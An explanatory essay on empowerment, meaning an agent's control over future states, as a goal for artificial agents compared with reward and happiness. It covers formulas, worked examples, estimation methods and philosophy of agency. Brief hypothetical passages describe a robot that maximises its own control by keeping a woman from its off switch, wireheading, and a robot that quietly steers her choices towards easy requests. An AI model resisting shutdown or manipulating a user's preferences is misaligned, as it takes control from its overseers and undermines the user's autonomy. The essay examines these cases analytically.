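# Agency or happiness as the goal of an artificial agent: the case for maximising control over future states, and its problems

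## What does it mean to make agency, reward or happiness an agent's goal?

An artificial agent is a program or machine that chooses actions to make some quantity, picked by its designers, as large as it can. The standard choice is reward, a number that scores what the agent does. Another candidate is happiness, either the agent's own or somebody else's. A third is agency, which its supporters understand as the ability to control future states, meaning how far an agent's choices determine what the world is like later. Three computer scientists proposed a mathematical form of this idea, called empowerment, in 2005. Researchers have since used it to build agents that maximise their own control and agents that maximise the control of the people they serve.

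### Agents, states and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. If a household robot serves Ruth, a woman who lives alone and walks with a stick, the robot is the agent and everything else, including Ruth, is its environment. The state is the situation at one moment, including where Ruth is, which doors are locked and how many plates are dirty. An action is anything the robot can do in one step, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which the agent acts, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal record and acts again. The observation is usually less than the full state, since a camera in the kitchen does not show the hall, but researchers often simplify by treating the two as the same.

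A policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the robot has seen so far. "If the sink is full and Ruth is not calling, wash up" would be a fragment of one. An objective is the quantity that a policy should make large, and it lets designers rank one policy above another. For reward, Murphy writes it as an expected sum:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

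Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $\pi$ is the policy, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the number the robot receives for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes. $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which results count.

The horizon determines which consequences count. A robot with a horizon of one minute loses nothing by leaving a chair in the hall, but with a horizon of a day the chair counts, because Ruth has to get past it in the dark. Many researchers replace the cut-off with a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ as much as one now. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much.

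In this set-up, $R$ does not have to be a score that somebody wrote down. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, start from the same states and actions but with no reward function. They estimate how much control the agent could exert from each state, then train a policy to visit states where that estimate is high, so the estimate replaces the reward. The word "reward" can therefore mean either whatever objective the learning algorithm maximises or a score that designers attach to states and actions because they approve of them. Reward is an alternative to happiness or control as a goal only in the second sense.

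### Why reward is not happiness

Suppose the designers give Ruth's robot 1 point for each clean plate and take away 5 for each broken one. The points are numbers in a computer's memory. They are used only in training, when software adjusts the robot's policy to earn larger totals. Ruth does not feel the points, and she may dislike the noise the robot makes while earning them. The robot need not feel them either. Whether an artificial agent might one day feel something is an open question, but the training works the same way whatever the answer.

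Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a neat formal reason for keeping the two apart. Add the same constant to every reward, and the learning problem does not change. Say that over 100 steps one policy earns the robot 40 points and another earns 25. With a bonus of 10 points at every step the totals become 1,040 and 1,025. The better policy is still better by 15, and the robot has no reason to do anything differently. If reward were happiness, though, the designers would have made the robot enormously happier by editing one line of code. (The argument needs a run of fixed or unending length. Where the robot could end the run early, a bonus for every step would give it a reason to carry on.)

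Their own proposal is that an agent's happiness is the gap between how well things turn out and how well it expected them to turn out:

$$\text{happiness}_t = r_t + \gamma\,\hat V(\text{after}) - \hat V(\text{before})$$

The term $r_t$ is the reward just received, and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of the rewards still to come, taken before and after the latest news. The paper's example is an air passenger who gets a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. Her reward at that moment is positive, but her happiness is sharply negative. Under this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however much reward it collects.

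Daswani and Leike tested their formula on data from 17,658 players of a smartphone gambling game who had rated their happiness as they played, but could not tell whether it fits people. It correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, and a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task that separated the size of a prize from the chance of winning it. Seventy-five people chose repeatedly between two racing cars, whose prizes varied at random, independently of each car's chance of winning. Every three or four races, the participants answered the question "How happy are you right now?" Their answers tracked how surprising the win or loss was, given what they had learned about the cars, better than they tracked how far the prize exceeded or fell short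 of its expected value. Winning did make people happier, with an average rating of 63.8 after a win and 34.5 after a loss when the odds were fixed, but the size of the prize mattered little. The study measured momentary mood in a game played for points, which is very different from satisfaction with a life, but it is evidence against inferring people's happiness from their total reward.

A formula can assign happiness to an agent that feels nothing. Daswani and Leike set aside the question of consciousness, and *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016) studies happiness in simple computational models that have no inner experience. A hedonic objective, by contrast, is to maximise felt happiness or pleasure and minimise suffering. A robot with that objective for Ruth has to infer how she feels from some outward sign, such as her face or her answer to Blain and Rutledge's question.

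### What control adds

An agent has control over future states when its choices determine which of several possible futures comes about. This is different from having a high score or a pleasant feeling. Ruth has a good deal of control in the morning if the hall is clear and her keys are on the hook, because she can choose whether to be in the garden, at her sister's or still in bed within the hour. If somebody takes her keys, she can no longer choose some of those futures, even if she had planned to stay in that day.

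*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment, which is an agent's potential to change the world. This generally differs from the change the agent actually makes. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states, and can tell them apart, has two futures to choose from. Formally, empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the states (or observations) that follow, measured in bits. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the agent can reach, so four futures give two bits and eight give three.

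Ruth, for example, might be wondering whether to go for a walk when there is ice on the garden path. A robot that maximises reward has reason to keep the door shut if its designers score it by the hours that pass without a fall. A robot that maximises Ruth's happiness might put on a film she loves, which she might well enjoy more than the walk. A robot that maximises her control would grit the path and leave her stick by the door. Whether she then chose the walk or the film would affect how well the robot met its goal only if the choice changed what she could do afterwards, for example by leading to a fall.

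### Whose reward, happiness or control?

An agent can be built to maximise its own reward, happiness or control, or that of people, and the choice of whose to maximise changes its behaviour at least as much as the choice among the three. A robot that maximises its own control has reason to hold the keys itself and to keep Ruth away from its off switch, while one that maximises Ruth's control hands her the keys and shows her the switch. The first objective is own empowerment and the second is human empowerment, but researchers often call both "empowerment". Ji and colleagues work on own empowerment, while Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, work on human empowerment. Their assistant tries to increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, whereas earlier assistants tried to guess her goal.

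| What the agent maximises | The agent's own | People's |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The robot collects points for clean plates. | The robot estimates what Ruth wants and acts on the estimate (goal inference). |
| Happiness | The robot maximises the gap that Daswani and Leike define, for instance by always expecting the worst. | The robot tries to raise Ruth's answers to "How happy are you right now?" |
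| Control | The agents of Ji and colleagues gather resources and build houses in a survival game. | The assistant of Du and colleagues helps a person operate a simulated machine without guessing her goal. |

Ruth has no reward signal that an engineer could read out. When researchers speak of a person's reward function, they mean a hypothetical scoring of outcomes that would account for her choices, and goal inference is the attempt to recover that scoring from what she does. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent that maximises its own happiness would be odd. If its expectations are fixed below the worst possible outcome, it is happy at every step but no longer does anything sensible. They add that an agent that aims at its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

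### The argument for control

The case for making control the goal runs as follows.

1. Agency is the ability to control future states.
2. Control over future states serves almost any goal.
3. Happiness and reward are hard to specify, and an agent can fake them.
4. Therefore control is a better general goal for an artificial agent than happiness or reward.

The first premise connects the mathematics to the everyday word "agency". Ji and colleagues, for instance, call empowerment "a measure of agency" in their opening sentence. A reader who rejects this premise could still accept that control is a good objective, but that would not show that agency is one.

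Klyubin and colleagues support the second premise with examples. Money makes more activities possible, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and in board games such as Othello a player should, other things being equal, prefer positions with more available moves. In each case, the agent has the advantage before deciding what to do with it. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) connects this with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

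The third premise concerns both specification and faking. Klyubin and colleagues complain that designers have to build and adjust a new utility function (a scoring of situations, much like a reward function) for each system and each task. People's own goals are also hard to work from. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), people may pursue their stated goals poorly, may not know their goals, and may change their preferences. The worry about faking is wireheading, in which an agent raises the reward or pleasure signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track.

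The conclusion follows from these premises only if one also assumes that control is easier to specify and harder to fake than its rivals. Klyubin and colleagues defend a modest version of the conclusion, which they sum up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". This is advice for an agent that has nothing more definite to go on. Cannell defends a much more ambitious version, in which a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values because "It simply needs to empower us." The 2005 argument also concerns an organism that keeps its own options open, while Cannell's concerns a machine that keeps people's options open for them.

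### From 2005 to the present

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, published two papers on empowerment in 2005. Their interest was biological as much as technical. They wanted a measure that any organism could follow without global knowledge of the world, and they conjectured that such a measure would help individuals survive and so speed up evolution. A later survey, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), described the aim as a utility function that is local, universal and independent of any task. Throughout this period, empowerment referred to the agent's own control.

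Research turned to assisting people in the late 2010s. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Salge and Polani with exploring AI agents whose explicit task is the empowerment of individual users. Du and colleagues followed in 2020 with a user study on a simulated remote-control task. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute while a person was steering, so they used a proxy that was faster to compute.

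*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2026) applies the idea to assistants built on language models. It reports that participants preferred the empowerment-trained assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, in a study of only 18 people. Heitzig and Potham (2025) want AI systems to explicitly empower people and to manage the balance of power between people and machines. *A Fair Objective* departs from the 2005 definition by measuring how wide a range of possible goals a person could attain. This measure doesn't require knowing which of those goals she has. Other work still trains agents to maximise their own empowerment. Ji and colleagues argue that earlier work had done this only in small or simple settings. They train their agents in Crafter, an open-ended survival game, where the agents learn early on to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

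## How is control over future states measured?

Counting the futures an agent can reach measures its control only when the result of every action is certain. When actions can fail, as most can, the count overstates control. The general definition of empowerment allows for failure by using three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication.

### From uncertainty to empowerment

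Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. If $X$ takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Ruth's location has an entropy of 2 bits if she is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and 0 bits if she is certain to be in the kitchen. If she is in the kitchen 90% of the time and in the hall otherwise, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because a guess of "kitchen" is usually right.

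Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it, take the uncertainty about the state and subtract the uncertainty that remains once you know the action:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

An action can carry a lot of information about a state without causing it. Ruth takes an umbrella on wet days, so her taking it carries information about the weather, which she does not control. Salge and colleagues exclude such cases by treating each action as an intervention, which means that the calculation sets the action independently of the circumstances and counts only its effects.

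Mutual information also depends on habit. If Ruth never touches the thermostat, her actions carry no information about the temperature of the house, even though she could change it. Channel capacity removes this dependence. A channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, as a crackling phone line turns spoken words into heard ones. Its capacity is the most information anyone could send through it by choosing how often to use each input. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the input, its later sensor reading as the output, and the world as the line between them. If the sensor shows the full state, empowerment in the present state $s$ is

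$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state at the end of the horizon, and $p(a)$ is how often the agent would take each action. The maximum is taken over every possible $p(a)$, so Ruth's neglect of the thermostat no longer lowers the result.

### A room of 25 cells

For example, a robot is in a room of 5 × 5 cells. At each step it can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and if it moves into a wall it stays in place. Since each move has only one possible result, $H(S'\mid A)$ is zero, and the robot's empowerment is the largest entropy it can give its future position, which it achieves when all the reachable cells are equally likely.

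From the centre, the robot can be in any of five cells after one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the four moves are blocked by walls and have the same effect as staying put. Only three outcomes remain, so empowerment falls to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

The corner also shows the effect of maximising over how often the robot picks each move. If it picked its five moves equally often there, it would stay put 60% of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to choose each of the two moves that change its position a third of the time.

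With two steps there are 25 sequences of moves, but many end in the same cell. The table also gives the counts for longer horizons.

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the centre | Bits | Cells reachable from a corner | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

### Actions that can fail

Suppose Ruth has a remote control with two buttons, one to open the blinds and one to close them. Each button works 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. There are two outcomes, so counting the possible futures would give her 1 bit of control.

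If Ruth presses the buttons equally often, the blinds end up open half the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. But once you know which button she pressed, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Her empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the buttons worked only half the time, her empowerment would be zero, although the blinds would still open and close. Control therefore requires more than being able to reach an outcome, since a reachable outcome may come about whatever Ruth does.

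Noise can even give a state with fewer reachable places the higher empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two places with a state from which it can aim at three but may land in the wrong one. In that example, the state with two places has the higher empowerment. In a case like this, two perfectly reliable targets would give 1 bit, while three targets that the agent hits 80% of the time, with the misses split evenly between the other two, would give 0.66 bits. If the agent hit them 90% of the time, three targets would give 1.02 bits, slightly more than the two reliable ones.

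### What the number depends on

The same agent in the same place can have very different empowerment values, depending on how the calculation is set up. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose comparing machines by their empowerment per joule. They warn that such figures are relative to a benchmark, and that comparisons make sense only if the horizon, noise and measurement resolution are stated and held fixed.

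The horizon matters because a short one misses most of the surroundings. Over one step, a robot with a wall two cells away in every direction has as much empowerment as one in an open field. A horizon can also be too long. In the last row of the table, eight steps are enough for the robot to reach any cell from any other, so every cell has 4.64 bits of empowerment and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent sees no structure in the world. Ji and colleagues used a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a fixed number of steps in a simulated room with a narrow door in the middle. At $\gamma = 0.5$, equivalent to a horizon of a step or two, empowerment was high both in the doorway and in the middle of each half of the room. At $\gamma = 0.95$, equivalent to about twenty steps, it was highest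 around the door.

Control can be measured over the states of the world or over what the agent observes. If it is measured over observations, changes that the agent can't perceive don't count. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an endless grid and computed empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells from anywhere, which is 5.93 bits. A fixed box got in the way and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push but not see made no difference. When the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end up in the same cell with the box in different places.

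Somebody therefore has to choose which variables to measure control over. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues measure control in the survival game Crafter only over what the agent carries. Had they included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health on purpose. Including too much can also make all states score the same again. This happens if an agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because every sequence of actions then leads to a different reading.

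Control can be measured over fixed sequences of actions or over policies that react to what the agent observes. Suppose Ruth has two doors, one to the garden and one to the street. Somebody swaps them at random every morning, and a sign on each door shows where it leads. If she must fix her actions in advance, either door leads to the garden half the time, so she has 0 bits of control over where she ends up. If she can follow a policy such as "take the door marked garden", she has 1 bit. The 2005 definition uses fixed sequences, called open-loop, because they are much easier to handle. Salge and colleagues expected that allowing reactions would change little in most cases. Both 2026 papers by Ji and colleagues use reactive policies because that is what a trained agent follows.

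**The world or the agent's beliefs about it.** Without the signs, the left door still leads to one definite place on any given morning. To someone who knows the arrangement, Ruth's choice fully determines where she goes, so her empowerment is 1 bit. Ruth doesn't know the arrangement, so her empowerment calculated from what she knows is 0 bits. On average, knowing more about the present state never lowers empowerment, but false beliefs can push an agent's own estimate either way. Ruth will underestimate her control if she wrongly believes that the front door is locked, and overestimate it if she wrongly believes that the door is open. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define empowerment as the channel capacity between actions and *anticipated* observations. They alter an artificial agent's internal model and use the resulting empowerment to distinguish low-agency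 versions of the agent from high-agency ones.

The choice of how finely to separate states matters most where position is continuous. Suppose a gripper can stop anywhere along a rail one metre long. If the measurement separates positions a centimetre apart, the gripper has about 100 outcomes, or 6.6 bits of control. At a millimetre it has about 10 bits, and each further factor of ten adds 3.3 more. Unless there is noise or a smallest distance that counts, the total has no limit. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that any number of distinct behaviours can fit into an arbitrarily small region of a continuous world. An agent there can therefore have very high empowerment while hardly being able to change anything noticeable.

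### Being in control and exerting control

Ji and colleagues use a hiker on a mountain to distinguish being in control from exerting control. At the peak she is in control of where she ends up, because she can choose among many trails. Once she sets off down one, she exerts that control, and she also gives some of it up if the way back is harder.

Potential empowerment measures what she could do from where she stands. Effective empowerment measures the control that a particular way of acting does exert. If $Z$ labels the plan the agent follows, $\pi$ is its set of plans, and $S_+$ is the later state, then

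$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s) = I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)$$

If eight trails lead from the peak to eight valleys, the peak has a potential empowerment of 3 bits, whoever is standing on it. A hiker who always takes the north trail has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. If she takes the north and south trails equally often, she has 1 bit, and if she takes all eight equally often, she has 3 bits.

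Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with separate, countable states, these bits also measure how much committing to a plan reduces the expected number of tries needed to reach a destination. If the hiker picked a trail at random on every outing, she would need eight outings on average to reach the north valley, but she needs only one if she commits to the north trail. Her empowerment is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over plans and destinations, so each bit halves the expected number of tries.

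The two measures lead to different behaviour when used as objectives. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, while one that maximises effective empowerment learns routes down that end in clearly different places. Empowerment was originally defined as potential empowerment. Many later methods for teaching machines varied skills maximise something close to effective empowerment, usually from a single starting point, and don't teach an agent to find the peak.

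### Computing empowerment

In a small world where the result of every action is certain, a computer can list every sequence of actions and count the different end states. When results are noisy, it also has to find the best mixture of actions. The standard tool for this is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe as follows.

1. Start with all actions equally likely.
2. For each action, calculate how far its results differ from the average results of the current mixture, in bits.
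3. Raise the probability of actions whose results stand out and lower the others, by multiplying each probability by 2 to the power of its score and rescaling so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat until the estimate of empowerment stops changing.

When the robot is in a corner of the 25-cell room, the calculation starts by giving each of its five actions a probability of 20%. Staying put and moving into either wall all leave the robot in the corner. That result has a 60% probability, so each of these three actions scores only 0.74 bits. The two moves that lead to a new cell score 2.32 bits each. One round of reweighting gives each of those two moves a probability of one third and splits the last third among the other three actions. The estimate of the robot's control rises from 1.37 to 1.58 bits, which is the exact answer. Noisy worlds generally take more rounds.

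The algorithm becomes impractical as the world grows. With five moves and ten steps there are 9,765,625 sequences, and the computer needs the probability of every result of each one. It then has to repeat the calculation for every state the agent might move to. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that add most to empowerment and extends each from its end point. But an agent with a camera has far too many possible images to list, and it usually doesn't know the probabilities either.

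In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a guessing game. A neural network, the decoder, receives the state at the start and the state at the end and has to work out which actions came between them. If it can usually tell, the actions must have left a recognisable mark on the world. Writing $q$ for the probability the decoder gives to the actions that the agent really took, the mutual information satisfies

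$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\geq\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big]$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. The computer can estimate it from the agent's own experience, without being given the probabilities that govern the world.

The bound is always too low when the decoder is imperfect, as Ruth's remote control shows. When the blinds are open, there is a 90% probability that she pressed "open". A decoder that assigns 90% gives the correct figure of 0.53 bits. One that assigns 70% gives 0.36, and one that assigns 99% gives 0.32, because the bound penalises its rare mistakes so heavily. Mohamed and Rezende improve the decoder and the mixture of actions in turn, then train another network to output the empowerment of a state directly. Where they could compute the exact values, their estimates followed them fairly closely ($r^2 = 0.90$) and were about 0.12 bits too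 low on average.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* uses the same principle with reactive skills instead of fixed sequences. A classifier tries to identify which skill the agent is using from its starting state and a later state. During training, one policy first moves the agent to a state that seems to offer a lot of control. The agent then carries out a skill from there, which tests the estimate. The estimate can be lower than potential empowerment if the classifier is poor at recognising skills or the agent has not yet learned the best ones.

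The direction of the errors matters because the estimate serves as a reward. Suppose Ruth's hall really offers the robot 3 bits, the kitchen 2 and the broom cupboard 1. An estimator that errs in both directions might give the cupboard 5 bits, and a robot that maximises the estimate would settle there. Maximising the estimate favours the states where it is most above the true value. A true lower bound can't give the cupboard more than 1 bit.

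This protection is only partial. If a robot has more control in the hall than in the kitchen, but the bound gives 1.5 bits for the hall and 1.8 for the kitchen, the bound can be valid in both rooms and the robot will still pick the worse one. An agent may also avoid a promising place because it hasn't yet learned to do much there. The guarantee holds only for exact averages, so estimates from limited experience can overshoot the true value.

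Even when the bound is correct, the information may not be useful. When Ji and colleagues measured control over all 42 variables describing a simulated ant and a ball, one version of their method learned to tell skills apart by tiny movements, so the estimated information was high but the behaviour was meaningless. They therefore also track simple facts about the agent's behaviour, such as how close the ant gets to the middle of its arena. I think the measure's most serious practical problem is that it gives trivial differences between futures the same weight as important ones.

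### Two related measures

Other formal goals also favour open futures but measure something different. (Goal-based power, from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, departs further still, since it scores a person's ability to attain possible goals.) Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose a physical force that pushes a system towards states from which its future paths are most varied:

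$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

$S_c$ is the entropy of the paths the system might follow over a time $\tau$ from the state $X$, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the push. In simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of a box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. It also made one disc knock a second into a tube to free a third, and made two discs pull a string together to bring an object within reach. The physicists describe the last two results as tool use and cooperation. However, the force measures variety, including variety produced by chance. Blinds that open and close at random have varied futures, but Ruth's empowerment over them is zero, because empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains after she has acted. In a fully deterministic system, the force vanishes but empowerment can still be positive. The robot in the 25-cell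 room, for example, has up to 4.64 bits.

The maximum occupancy principle makes variety of action a goal in itself. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to pass through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible, and that they seek rewards such as food only because these let them keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as an inversion of the usual view, in which curiosity exists to serve reward. For an agent that sees the full state, the quantity to maximise is

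$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,A_t)\Big)\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on varied results. Potential empowerment scores what an agent could do, but this formula scores the variety it actually produces, so a hiker who sits on the peak forever gains little. It also counts five different actions as variety even if they all have the same effect, which would give an empowerment of zero. If $\beta$ is positive, the formula rewards the uncertainty after an action that empowerment subtracts. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the two objectives on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, using $\beta = 0$. The agent lost energy at every step, could no longer move once it ran out, and could tell for certain whether a source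 held food only by going there. Agents that followed the occupancy principle roamed widely and often switched between the two sources. Agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one of them, where they had more control over what they would observe next.

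## Is the ability to control future states the same as agency?

The argument for control begins by defining agency as the ability to control future states, which makes agency measurable. Anyone who knows a system's possible actions and their effects can calculate its empowerment, a measure of this control, without a theory of mind. The same calculation therefore works for a bacterium, a robot and a person. The definition also fits the ordinary thought that a person who can change nothing has no agency, even if she feels busy pulling levers that have no effect.

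Older usage also supports equating agency with control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest known English use of "agent", in a treatise on alchemy from 1471, meant a force capable of acting on matter. *Agents and Their Actions* (Alvarez and Hyman, 1998) starts from a similarly broad sense, in which an agent is anything that makes things happen, so oxygen is an agent when it rusts iron. But people who want a machine to protect or increase agency don't mean agency in this broad sense. Agency plausibly requires control, but their purpose also requires that agency consist of nothing more than control, and several cases count against that.

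### Cases that separate control from agency

Suppose a machine sets the floodgates of a dam. The gates have 16 settings, each producing a different water level downstream, and every hour the machine picks one at random. Its empowerment is 4 bits and its choices affect thousands of people, yet it isn't trying to bring anything about. Empowerment doesn't reflect this lack of a goal, because it measures what could be done with the gates, regardless of what chooses the setting.

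Effective empowerment is no better as a measure of agency, because the random machine still scores 4 bits and a purposeful agent can score zero. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could kick the ball almost anywhere but has only one option because she wants to score. Their experiment uses a simulated maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. Both arms are traps, and a third spot holds a cue that shows where the cheese is. An agent that wants the cheese always visits the cue first and then takes the cheese, so its effective empowerment is zero even though it acts sensibly.

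Wilson and colleagues therefore score agents by how much control the agents believe they could exert. An agent scores 1 bit at the start, 1.58 bits after visiting the cue and 0 bits in a trap. The score doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so an agent with the same beliefs but no preferences would also score 1.58 bits if it wandered to the cue by chance. Their definition of agency requires action that comes from both beliefs and desires, so the score measures only part of what they define.

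A person can also have many options and never use them. Suppose Ruth's keys are on the hook and the hall is clear, but she hasn't left the house for a year. If she thinks about the garden every morning and prefers her book, she exercises her agency by staying in. If an illness has left her unable to form a plan, she has lost something central to agency. Her potential empowerment is the same in both cases, because the calculation treats every movement her body could make as one she could choose. A defender could reply that an action Ruth can't bring herself to choose isn't really available to her. Excluding such actions would correct the number, but it would require a theory of what she is able to decide, and one of the definition's attractions was that it didn't need such a theory.

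A prisoner whose cell had a thousand switches, each controlling one light, could produce $2^{1000}$ patterns, which would give her 1,000 bits of control. A free woman who could reach any of a million places, and do nothing else, would have about 20. If the measure distinguished only two locations, inside the cell and outside it, unlocking the door would give the prisoner one more bit, the same as installing another light. Designers can avoid this by measuring control over her location and ignoring the lights, but they are then relying on their own judgement of what matters in a life, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

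The last case is harder to repair. Ruth's robot does everything she asks, but over the past year it has steered her towards requests that are easy to carry out. It praised her choice whenever she asked for tea or television, and brought up the weather whenever she mentioned the garden. Now she asks only for tea and television. The robot would still take her to the garden if she asked, so her potential empowerment is unchanged. Her effective empowerment has fallen, but it would have fallen just as far if she had come to prefer tea and television on her own.

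### Accounts that start from aims

Philosophers of action usually start from intentional action, which the floodgate machine lacks. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if one can ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. Donald Davidson held that the reason, a belief together with a desire, also causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the two with establishing the standard conception of action, and Davidson took agency to be essentially intentional action. The question of why the machine chose setting 11 has no answer of this kind.

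On this view, an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. If Ruth opens the blinds to let in the sun and the rattle wakes the cat, she opened the blinds for a reason, but she had no reason for waking the cat and may not know she woke it. Empowerment doesn't distinguish between these effects. If the rattle always wakes the cat, then by this measure Ruth has as much control over whether the cat wakes as over whether the blinds open.

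This account requires beliefs and desires that a simple animal or machine may not have, so some philosophers resist equating agency with intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity such as a spider's, to intentional action and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. The control definition doesn't require a goal, which even the spider has.

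*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify aims without assuming a mind. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that fits a pipe can stop the water as well as a plumber could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

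Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse goes left or right, and 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese in 70% of attempts and going left in 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A toy mouse that can move either way but is programmed to always choose right does equally well until the experimenter moves the cheese, and then keeps going right. Both mice have an empowerment of 0.19 bits, since the ice limits them equally, but only the live mouse is an agent by this test.

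The test's result for thermostats is less obvious. If somebody swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat still signals for "heat" in a cold room, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer adapts. If Ruth's robot stopped learning when it left the factory, its aims would come largely from its training.

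### Agency relative to a frame

Whether the thermostat is an agent thus depends on where one draws the boundary around it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

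Each condition leaves something for the observer to decide. Ruth's stick could count as part of her when she feels for a kerb with it, and as part of her surroundings when she looks for it under the sofa. What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. A broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone can't settle whether they have goals, because a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour. A robot that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if any change of output is enough, but not if its rule has to change.

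The argument is philosophical, and the paper gives neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. It also calls the choices arbitrary, which its examples don't fully support. Attributing a goal to a working thermostat helps predict what it will do when somebody opens a window, while attributing one to a rock adds nothing to what gravity already explains. Abel and colleagues themselves mention usefulness as a possible principle for choosing a frame, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

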